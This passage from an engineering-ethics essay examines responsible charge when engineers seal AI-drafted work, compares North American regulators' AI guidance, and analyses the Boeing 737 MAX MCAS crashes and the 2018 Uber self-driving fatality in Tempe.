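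The Board justified the change by arguing that the code must reflect prevailing practice and not impose an impossible standard. That was sensible when the alternative was forbidding chief engineers to delegate. But if most engineers come to check AI-drafted plans as briefly as Engineer A did, the same argument would support lowering the standard again. The Missouri Court of Appeals, by contrast, refused in the Hyatt Regency case to let common practice excuse engineers from a statute.

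NSPE's Case 98-3, *Use Of CD-ROM For Highway Design*, concerned competence. A chemical engineer with no experience designing or building facilities received an advertisement for a CD-ROM that would supposedly let him carry out any construction project by pointing and clicking. Someone who had never designed a highway, for example, could just click on "Highways". The engineer ordered the disc and began offering design and construction services. The Board found this unethical and compared it to buying a certificate from a diploma mill, because the engineer was in effect certifying his own competence.

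Engineer A was in a different position, because A understood groundwater but lacked experience with the drafting tool and no longer had Engineer B's review. The Board found that A was working in a compromised manner but was not incompetent. The CD-ROM case explains why an engineer may not use software to enter an unfamiliar field. It applies less directly to an engineer who knows the field but trusts the software too much, so the Board had to rely on the concept of responsible charge to address the plans.

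### Whether checking a generated design is enough

The Board quoted the society's position on responsible charge, which requires involvement "from conception to completion" and not just a review of finished documents. Applied strictly, this requirement would count against both the report and the plans, because A reviewed them after the software had drafted them. But the Board mostly considered how thoroughly A had checked the work. It accepted the report because A had checked it thoroughly, and criticised the plans largely because A had not.

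The two results are still defensible. A knew the site and had gathered the material for the report. A reader can also check much of a report about a chemical one statement at a time. Plans are harder to check this way because their safety depends on how the parts work together and on whether anything is missing. An engineer could confirm that every pipe on a drawing has the right diameter and not notice that the drawing lacks a shut-off valve.

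Errors in written statements can also be easy to miss. *Reasonable Control* (2026), a Legal 500 article on architects' use of AI, gives the example of a code study that cites a fire-resistance provision that does not exist in the edition of the building code in force. The language model has combined the base code with another jurisdiction's amendment. The architect reads the conclusion and seals the set, and nobody is assigned to look up the provision.

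Another ruling by NSPE's Board helps show what involvement means. A public agency chose how to repair each segment of its underground utility lines and hired a firm to prepare the drawings. An engineer at the firm, qualified to design such repairs, reviewed the drawings but had not made the engineering decisions or received the data on the condition of the lines. The Board held that the engineer could not ethically seal the drawings and suggested that the agency's own engineers seal them.

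In that case other people had made the decisions and could take responsibility for them. If the decisions in a generated design come from a tool, there is no engineer behind the tool who can seal the design. The engineer using the tool must therefore adopt those decisions as her own, or the design has no engineer in responsible charge.

She could do this by getting involved before the tool produces anything. Engineer A could have compared the options for the groundwater system, chosen one, set the flow rates and listed every safety feature that the local regulations required. The tool could then have drawn a layout for A to question and correct before it went on to the specifications. Finally, A could have checked the plans against the list, which would have made the missing safety features much easier to notice. The Board similarly advises setting guidelines and constraints at the start,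 challenging the recommendations and understanding the results before accepting them.

One might object that it should not matter whether the engineer checks each decision before or after the drawing exists, since the design is equally safe either way. This objection has some merit. One reason to involve a supervisor early is that rejecting a finished design wastes months of work, which puts pressure on her to accept it. An AI tool can produce another design quickly, so an engineer who comes in late is freer to reject the first one. California's more permissive rule would probably allow late review if she actually examined each decision.

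A finished drawing does not show which decisions the tool made. An engineer who starts with the drawing has to identify each choice and work out what the alternatives were. She is also likely to let the existing layout limit what she considers. Checking can satisfy the duty, but only if she knows enough about the problem to have made the main decisions herself and reconsiders them during her review. Entering a request and inspecting the output for visible mistakes is not enough.

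### The comparison with an intern

The Board compared using AI to directing an engineering intern to solve a problem. The comparison is useful because engineers are already responsible for the work of interns they supervise. An intern cannot seal plans, and the engineer who seals them is responsible for a bad design even if the intern drew it.

The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) states that AI "cannot be held accountable" and cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgment. This difference between AI and a human drafter may matter less to the public than it first appears. Missouri revoked the licences of Duncan and Gillum, and protecting the public did not depend on sanctioning the technician who had compared the shop drawings with the design. Likewise, a board can revoke Engineer A's licence whether a person or a program drafted the plans.

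An AI tool's lack of accountability matters more inside the firm. An intern has a reputation and a future licence to protect, so she has reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure, and her supervisor can reasonably rely on that to some extent. An AI tool may also flag problems, but it has no reputation or licence to protect, so when it flags none, that is weaker evidence that the work is sound.

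A supervisor also learns which tasks an intern does well, but experience with an AI tool is a less dependable guide. Engineers and Geoscientists BC warns that a "static" system, which does not change after training, may still respond very differently to small changes in its inputs, and that a "dynamic" system may give different results as it learns. A new version of the tool can also behave differently from the last one. A supervisor can often see from an intern's rough draft where she struggled, but the AI-drafted introduction in Case 24-2 was the most polished part of the report.

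The comparison also fails for confidentiality. An engineer can ordinarily show a client's file to an intern at the same firm, who is bound by the firm's obligations. An outside AI service may not be, which is why the Board expected A to ask the client first.

The intern comparison describes the engineer's duties fairly well, but it overstates how much she can rely on the AI. A safer comparison would be an intern she has never met and cannot reliably question about the reasons for a choice. In practice, an intern may well be the one using the AI. According to Engineers and Geoscientists BC, an engineer who takes responsibility for a subordinate's work must apply the same standard of care as if she had used the tool herself.

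### What the regulators require

Regulators in the United States and Canada have mostly issued guidance about existing duties instead of new binding rules. NCEES, the organisation of state licensing boards, held workshops on AI at its annual meeting in August 2025, according to its *Minutes and Reference Material* (2025). Under its Position Statement 6.10, adopted the same year, licensed professionals are ultimately responsible for decisions and should independently check AI outputs before using them.

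The legal status of the NCEES position statement depends on what each state does with it. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026). The board explained that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule, but thought it prudent to share because of a noticeable national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. NCEES asks its member boards to develop specific guidelines or rules.

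North Carolina has tied its guidance more closely to binding law. The state's Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors applies its existing responsible-charge rule to AI in *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025). An engineer who breaks that rule cannot defend herself by arguing that the AI document is only a guideline.

The Canadian texts also differ in force. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) is general advice from Alberta's regulator, but the practice standards it refers to still apply. British Columbia's advisory explains how to meet existing bylaws on checking, supervision, records and independent review. PEO, Ontario's regulator, has since adopted that advisory, listing it as a practice guideline in *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2025)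 and telling engineers to apply Ontario's own law. PEGNL, the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, published its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026 and warned that failing to follow its guidelines could lead to discipline.

The table compares the five texts.

| | NCEES 6.10 | North Carolina | Alberta | British Columbia (adopted in Ontario) | Newfoundland and Labrador |
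|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Independent checks before use | Engineer must be able to reproduce the output without AI | Confirm results as with other software, calculators or lookup tables | Suggests running test cases; may need repeating at each use if the system changes over time | Test on problems with known answers; verify outputs independently |
| Records | Methods, data sources and assumptions | Inputs, outputs, processing methods and validation | No separate rule for AI | Tool, version, inputs and outputs where relevant; keep project records at least 10 years | Tool, version, role in the work and validation steps |
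| Disclosure | No rule on telling clients | No rule on telling clients | General advice to inform employers or clients about emerging technologies | No explicit rule; consider sharing the risks with clients | Engineer must disclose AI that materially influences a deliverable |
| Opaque models | Understand capabilities and limitations | Engineer must fully understand the results | Do not use AI without understanding its risks and limitations | Do not rely on outputs in safety or environmental work without understanding the reasoning behind them | Permits them with checks on the vendor and closer professional review |
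| Duties of firms | None specific | None specific | Maintain knowledge of emerging technologies | Documented quality management; consider AI policies and training | Internal policies, approved tools, regular audits and training |

Rules on verification reflect different ideas of what an AI tool is. APEGA tells engineers to treat AI results like those from a calculator, which engineers seldom check one by one once they know the calculator works. This comparison suits a language model less well than a stable tool with a narrow task, because a correct answer to one question gives limited assurance about the next. APEGA still requires engineers to confirm that the results are accurate and appropriate.

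North Carolina's requirement that an engineer be able to reproduce the output without AI is the strictest. It would prevent the chemical engineer with the CD-ROM from designing a highway, because he could not have designed one himself. But it could also rule out some good uses. Suppose a program searches thousands of layouts for a steel frame and finds an unusually light one. An engineer might never have found that layout alone, but she could calculate whether it is strong enough. The rule forbids her to use it if "reproduce" means finding the same design unaided, but not if it means confirming the calculations by ordinary methods. The second reading fits the purpose of responsible charge better, though the board's wording leaves room for the first.

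The engineering regulators in British Columbia and Newfoundland differ most sharply on opaque models, whose internal reasoning nobody can readily inspect. Engineers and Geoscientists BC tells engineers not to rely on AI outputs in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind them. Taken literally, this would bar Engineer A from using most language models to design the groundwater system, however carefully A checked the plans. Newfoundland's regulator, PEGNL, accepts that fully verifying such a tool's internal logic may be impractical. It allows engineers to use one if they examine the vendor's reputation and published limitations, consider whether the tool suits the task, and review the outputs more closely.

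PEGNL's approach seems better for designs that an engineer can check by independent calculation, since a program can draw a sound pipe layout even if no one understands how it works. British Columbia's is safer when the engineer cannot check the result. Its advisory gives the example of scoring a large data set that cannot be fully verified before the decision. In that case, closer review may mean little more than looking at a list of scores. The Legal 500 article sensibly suggests that architects base the extent of their review on how hard the output is to check and what could happen if it is wrong.

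The guidance also differs on who must act. NCEES and North Carolina address the individual licensee, but Engineer A's problem was partly organisational, since nobody had replaced Engineer B as reviewer. PEGNL makes firms responsible for approving tools, auditing their use and training staff. In British Columbia, a separate professional must independently review any work that a risk assessment classifies as high-risk. Such a review might have caught A's errors before the plans reached the client. PEGNL goes too far in listing compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, among the minimum steps for verifying a tool. An engineer checking a drawing could hardly do that alone, and British Columbia mentions the standard only as something that may help firms.

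In Alberta, APEGA requires licensed professionals who develop AI products to authenticate and validate them, while the British Columbia advisory covers only the use of other people's tools. Alberta's requirement therefore applies to some engineers who build automated systems, provided they are licensed there.

A few bodies have adopted joint or stricter positions. On 14 January 2026 the Interorganizational Council on Regulation (ICOR), which brings together regulatory organisations for architecture, interior design, landscape architecture, and engineering and surveying, approved a public statement on AI. According to CLARB, the council's landscape architecture member, the four organisations affirmed that AI can support practice but cannot replace professional judgment, ethical responsibility or regulatory accountability. That position is consistent with every text in the table, so it does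 not settle their disagreements.

The Mississippi State Board of Architecture's *New Rules* (2026), which took effect on 8 June 2026, bar architects from delegating critical decision-making responsibilities to artificial intelligence or other automated systems. To apply the rule, the board would have to distinguish critical decisions from ordinary drafting, which may be difficult when a tool makes both kinds of choice in the same drawing.

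### Whether the client should know

The Board's reasoning on disclosure in Case 24-2 is not entirely consistent. In its discussion, the Board says that AI had "fundamentally shaped" the report and the plans, and that this warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, it compares AI to other design software and finds no professional or ethical obligation to disclose it, though it advises engineers to consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The software comparison also differs from the Board's approach to supervision, where it treats AI like an intern.

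There is a reasonable case for the Board's conclusion. A client hires an engineer for her judgment, and engineers do not normally list every program they use. She is equally responsible for the work whether or not she discloses that she used AI. An engineer might even treat the disclosure as a disclaimer and check the work less carefully.

PEGNL requires engineers to tell clients, regulators or stakeholders when AI materially influences a document or other product the engineer supplies. Engineers must also tell clients when AI influences a project's outcomes, timelines or costs, so that clients can give informed consent. PEGNL does not accept disclosure as an excuse. Choosing an AI tool does not reduce engineers' accountability, and they cannot blame software in disciplinary proceedings.

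Newfoundland's rule seems better for work like Engineer A's plans. Under it, Client W could have asked how A had checked the plans, refused to let A upload private data, or paid for an independent review. Client W happened to find the errors, but many clients could not have done so.

The hard part is deciding what counts as material. British Columbia draws a useful line for record-keeping. An engineer may not need to document AI help with grammar or paragraph structure if she reviews the text, but she must document AI-generated results and design decisions. By that standard, the plans in Case 24-2 are clearly material, and the report probably is too, because the software synthesised technical information as well as improving the prose. PEGNL is less clear about small uses. It requires engineers to disclose material influence, but it also asks for references to the tools and verification steps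 in all reports that involved AI, which might include a report with only a few corrected sentences.

### Complaints and evidence

No disciplinary case against an engineer for sealing AI-drafted work has come to light, though one may have gone unnoticed. APEGA intends to handle complaints about AI the same way as other complaints. PEGNL's complaints committee will consider how the engineer verified the work, what professional oversight she applied and how openly she reported using AI. If she used a commercial language model, the committee will also consider whether she investigated the vendor, since she usually cannot trace the training data.

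Engineer A could answer some of these questions about the report by producing the journal articles and search results used to check it. For the plans, A could show little beyond a brief look and a few adjustments. Records do not prove that a review was good, but an engineer without them may end up in Duncan's position after the Hyatt Regency collapse, when he said he had done a calculation but his firm's files contained no trace of it.

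## Boeing's MCAS and designs that count on a human to intervene

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft's engineers relied on airline pilots to catch a malfunction in flight, within seconds, whereas an engineer who seals a drawing can check it before anyone builds from it. False sensor readings set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

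Much of the public detail comes from the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, so its judgments of Boeing's motives deserve some caution. But its technical account rests largely on Boeing's own documents, and it agrees on the main points with the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of experts from NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and other civil aviation authorities.

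### How MCAS worked

Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011 in response to a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The company believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it put larger engines on the existing 737. The old engines already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones higher and further forward. In this position, their thrust tended to pitch the nose up further when the aircraft was at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This brought the aircraft closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. Pilots in a tight test turn also felt the control column resist less as they pulled back, whereas the FAA requires a smooth transition. Boeing considered small metal vanes on the wings, found them unsatisfactory, and then turned to software.

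MCAS worked as follows:

1. A sensor on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack.
2. If the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, and the measured angle was too high, the flight control computer activated MCAS.
3. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.
4. MCAS could then reset and, if the measured angle was still too high, push the nose down again.

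Each aircraft had two of these sensors, one on either side, but MCAS read only one on any given flight. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS did not check it against the other. Such a fault was foreseeable. The sensors stick out near the aircraft's nose, where birds and airport equipment hit them. The committee cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment.

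The first version of MCAS could tilt the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. It activated only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, so one false reading in an ordinary climb should not have set it off. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit about fourfold, to 2.5 degrees.

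Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 refuelling tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation and had limited power. Pilots could stop it by pulling back on the control column. On the MAX, they had to use two cut-out switches that removed electrical power from the stabilizer.

MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after only two activations if the pilot did nothing to counter them.

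### The pilots as a safeguard

Boeing's engineers had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. They assumed that pilots would take this for a runaway stabilizer, a familiar malfunction in which the motor drives the stabilizer toward its limit, and would follow the usual procedure. In its guidance, the FAA presumes that pilots recognise a runaway and complete the procedure within four seconds.

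That assumption affected how serious the engineers considered the failure. The FAA calls a failure "catastrophic" if it is likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and under its guidance no single component should be able to cause one. Boeing classified a false activation as "hazardous", a less serious category, because it expected pilots to stop it in time, so it did not have to give MCAS a second sensor.

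Boeing had evidence against the assumption almost from the start. In a simulator assessment in 2012, one test pilot, helped by a colleague, recognised and countered the failure in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result catastrophic, because by then the crew could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer, assuming that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough", asked colleagues whether they should classify the failure as catastrophic, but they left it as hazardous.

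Two pilots are too few to show how often crews would be slow, but one slow response out of two was a strong reason to test more. These were also test pilots in an assessment of stabilizer failures, so they were probably better prepared than an airline crew would be. Between 2015 and 2018, Boeing's engineers repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents, with almost the same wording before and after the redesign. Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of anyone sending these documents to the FAA.

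The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests also left out some of the alerts that could accompany the failure. On the Lion Air flight, the same false reading that triggered MCAS also produced wrong airspeed and altitude displays and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. A runaway stabilizer does not normally come with this set of warnings, so the failure did not look like the malfunction the pilots knew.

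The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise a malfunction, and noted that pilots in real accidents have sometimes taken much longer. Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation also give reason to doubt the guidance.

The day before the Lion Air crash, MCAS activated wrongly on the same aircraft, but the crew landed safely. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, worked out what was happening and told the other two to use the cut-out switches. A crew could therefore stop MCAS, but this one had the help of a third pilot, which Boeing could not count on.

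### What pilots knew

Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. One of Boeing's main goals was for pilots of the previous 737 to need no simulator training to fly the MAX. At a meeting in 2013, employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might mean "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, an older function that also moved the stabilizer.

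On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the stronger MCAS, the 737's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let Boeing leave MCAS out of the crew manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that a manual should give pilots what they need to fly the aircraft, not educate them on the details of each system. This is reasonable up to a point, since no pilot can keep every function in mind and the procedure for a runaway stabilizer is the same whatever the cause. But a crew has to recognise the problem first, and the Indonesian investigators thought that pilots who had never heard of MCAS might mistake its movements for those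 of the speed trim system.

Boeing had also intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. A software error kept the alert from working on more than 80 percent of the aircraft. Boeing knew this by August 2017, postponed the repair until 2020 and did not tell airlines. In 2018 it supplied Lion Air with a manual that described a working alert.

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing's first bulletin to airlines and the FAA's emergency order did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November 2018, but four months later the Ethiopian Airlines crew still could not recover. Telling airlines about MCAS did not ensure that every crew could stop it.

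### Company engineers who act for the regulator

An aircraft manufacturer must show the FAA that its design meets safety rules. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorises some of the company's own employees to do part of the checking on its behalf. Boeing pays its authorised representatives, but they are supposed to act in the interests of the FAA and the flying public. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

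Delegation makes practical sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best and the FAA could hardly repeat all their work. But an authorised representative has to judge colleagues' work while the employer is trying to meet a delivery schedule. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the joint review panel found signs of "undue pressures" on Boeing's representatives. According to Insurance Journal (2019), the panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists and that they knew too little about MCAS.

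The FAA initially kept the authority to approve two safety analyses relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted one and delegated its approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because it needed corrections, but authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. Two months later it certified the aircraft. Boeing's own representatives could therefore approve the safety analyses, and Boeing had also proposed the hazard classification.

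Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that employees had repeatedly described the system to regulators as new, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version in flight tests. The joint review panel agreed that the FAA had some knowledge of MCAS, but found that the information had reached disconnected groups in fragments. Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the low-speed version. The FAA's certification process produced 88 issue papers on the MAX, but none was specifically about MCAS. The panel thought such a paper would probably have identified the serious danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column.

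Even if FAA specialists had been better informed, their managers might have overruled them. In February 2019, FAA specialists rejected Boeing's removal of copper foil that helped protect another aircraft, the 787, from fuel-tank fires after lightning strikes. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers overruled the specialists a week later.

### Who could decide and who knew

The people with the authority to change MCAS mostly lacked the knowledge that would have made them do so.

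| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's stability and control engineers | A test pilot had taken more than ten seconds | Treat the failure as catastrophic and design for it |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | At least four had access to the ten-second result, and one had asked about the single sensor | Tell the FAA |
| The chief project engineer | Not the single sensor, the repeated activation or the ten-second result | Refuse the redesign |
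| FAA specialists | That MCAS existed, but not the ten-second result or the full extent of its authority | Require a closer review |
| Airline pilots | In most cases, not even that MCAS existed | Use the cut-out switches, within seconds |

Exchanges in June 2016 show how concerns about MCAS were dropped inside Boeing. A test pilot found that MCAS was countering his attempts to trim the aircraft. One engineer asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue and was told that it was not, except that a pilot "could fight the MCAS input and over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A review meeting on 22 June decided that MCAS needed no redesign to deal with a false reading, and Boeing left the reasoning out of the formal certification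 records.

This is the problem of many hands Dennis Thompson described. His method of looking for particular failures works fairly well here. Somebody gave a wrong answer about the shutdown without checking it, the people at the review meeting accepted a weak argument, and the authorised representatives did not pass on a test result that was directly relevant to the hazard classification. The committee found that no specific rule required them to pass on such concerns, which makes the omission easier to understand but not good engineering. Each failure still seems small beside 346 deaths, a difficulty Thompson acknowledged.

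Thompson's remedy is to name someone in advance to oversee the whole. Boeing had such a person in Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, who told the committee that he was responsible for the aircraft's requirements, design, testing and certification. But no engineers reported to him directly, and he said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". When he approved MCAS, he did not know that it used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had been too slow to respond to it.

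No one can know every function of an airliner in detail, so it would be unfair to hold Teal to the standard Missouri applied to Jack Gillum. But Teal was approving a specific change, and a short briefing could have covered the three facts he lacked. He could not have answered the questions in California's test of responsible charge.

### Who faced sanctions

Forkner was the only individual to stand trial. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him in March 2022. Teal moved to the same position on Boeing's 777X in 2017 and still held it when the committee published its findings. The FAA revoked the certificate of Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair firm that had rebuilt the faulty sensor on the Lion Air aircraft.

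The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with defrauding the government by misleading the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if the company paid a settlement and complied with anti-fraud laws. In 2024 prosecutors decided that Boeing had violated the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal.

In May 2025 the department proposed dropping the charge in return for payments and investments of about $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million for the victims' families and $455 million for compliance, safety and quality programmes. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025. He did not think this was in the public interest but concluded he had no authority to prevent it.

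On 31 March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). The families disagreed about the deal. Boeing's lawyer said more than 60 had supported it, while 31 had asked the court to revive the prosecution. Yamat's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court* quotes one of the bereaved, Paul Njoroge, who felt there would be no "meaningful accountability without a trial". Families have also sued for damages, and Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* describes preparations for a third jury trial in Illinois over the Ethiopian crash.

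The criminal charge concerned what Boeing had told the FAA. It did not require a court to decide whether the design relied too heavily on pilots, although the two questions are connected. Paul Cassell, the lawyer for the families who opposed the deal, argues in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that if Boeing had been honest, pilots would have received training that would have prevented both crashes.

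### Whether engineers must show that people can intervene

If a system is safe only when someone else intervenes, there is a good argument that the engineers who designed it must show that an ordinary person can do so. Boeing's safety analysis relied on the pilots' reaction just as it relied on mechanical parts, and engineers should test such a reaction as they test the parts. They are also best placed to test it, since pilots cannot rehearse a response to a system they have never heard of, and regulators can question only the test results they are shown.

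US regulations already require certification analyses to cover what warnings the crew will receive, whether the crew can detect the fault and what corrective action it must take. If designers skip this work, the operator may become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who is blamed for a system they had little control over.

A counterargument is that trained operators and regulators share responsibility. Boeing told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had considered repeated MCAS activation and judged that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds came from FAA guidance, and the FAA certified the aircraft. The agency's draft review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had told it, but no violations of the rules.

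Airlines also had maintenance, record-keeping and training duties that designers could not perform for them. Investigators found that photographs supposedly documenting the sensor repair on the Lion Air aircraft showed a different plane. The captain of that aircraft's previous flight did not record that his crew had used the cut-out switches, so the next crew did not know. The captain of the Ethiopian Airlines flight had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator.

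These points are a good reason not to blame Boeing's engineers for everything, but the engineers were still responsible for testing their assumption. People can share responsibility for safety only if they have the necessary information, and Boeing left both the FAA and the pilots without important parts of it. An engineer may reasonably rely on a regulator's figure until her own evidence contradicts it, as Boeing's evidence did in 2012.

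The duty should not require engineers to prove that every pilot would succeed. They could put ordinary airline crews in a simulator without telling them which failure to expect, and reproduce all the alarms that a false reading would set off. They should then look at the slowest crews as well as the typical reaction time. If 95 crews in 100 reacted within four seconds and the other five took more than ten, the typical time would look reassuring, but one false activation in twenty could destroy an aircraft.

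Such tests could not represent every crew or every emergency, so engineers should treat a doubtful result as a reason to change the design. The MAX already had a second sensor that MCAS could have used, and after the crashes Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and MCAS's authority over the stabilizer as safety issues. Where no second sensor is available, engineers can still give the automation less power or the operator more time, as Boeing had done on the tanker by letting MCAS move the stabilizer only once.

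## The Uber crash in Tempe and the question of who could be blamed

Unlike most of the pilots Boeing relied on, who had never heard of MCAS, Uber's operator had the sole job of watching the automation. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving equipment struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat and had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds. Herzberg was the first person to die in a crash with an autonomous test vehicle.

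Most of the detail about the crash comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency looks for causes and leaves questions of fault to others.

### What the software made of a woman with a bicycle

The car was driving itself in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph. It carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and predicted its path from that class and its past positions. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a spot with no crosswalk.

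| Seconds before impact | Class assigned to Herzberg | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two paths | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
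| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alarm sounded, gradual slowing planned |
| 0.02 | | | Vasquez turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software could not work out that she was walking across the road. Whenever it changed an object's class, it discarded the object's past positions, which it needed to tell how the object was moving. It treated an object newly classed as "other" as stationary, and it expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane.

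Uber's software also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber knew that people crossed this way but left the hazard largely to the operator. Its trainees practised on a closed course with motorised dummies representing jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they routinely met real ones.

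After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the newer version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own software and already knew what had gone wrong, but the result suggests that the fault lay largely in rules that engineers could rewrite.

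### Brakes that waited

The software counted a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required slowing at more than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or building up the braking very quickly. In an emergency it withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber called action suppression. Engineers had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator got no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to soften the impact.

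Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of those followed sudden braking, but a car that often braked for nothing would surely be hit from behind more often. Still, the risk of being hit from behind is a poor reason to avoid hard braking once a collision looks certain, since a slower impact is much more survivable.

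The software's limits mattered because full braking when the emergency began might just have stopped the car before it hit Herzberg, according to a rough calculation from the recorded speeds. The car was then travelling at about 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from her. To stop within a distance d from a speed v, a car must slow at v²/2d, which here is about 8.4 metres per second squared, or 0.85 g. Police tests showed that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. This calculation ignores the time brakes take to respond.

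But the software could not brake harder than 0.71 g, and it could increase the braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. In the 1.2 seconds left, braking that built up at that rate would have reduced the speed by only about 8 mph. Removing the one-second delay would have helped little unless Uber had also relaxed these limits, as it later did.

The Volvo had its own pedestrian warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of how Herzberg crossed the road. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse, but a British research centre got broadly similar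 results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. The conflict between the two systems was real, but engineers were able to solve it. Uber had put the cars on public roads before they did.

### One operator instead of two

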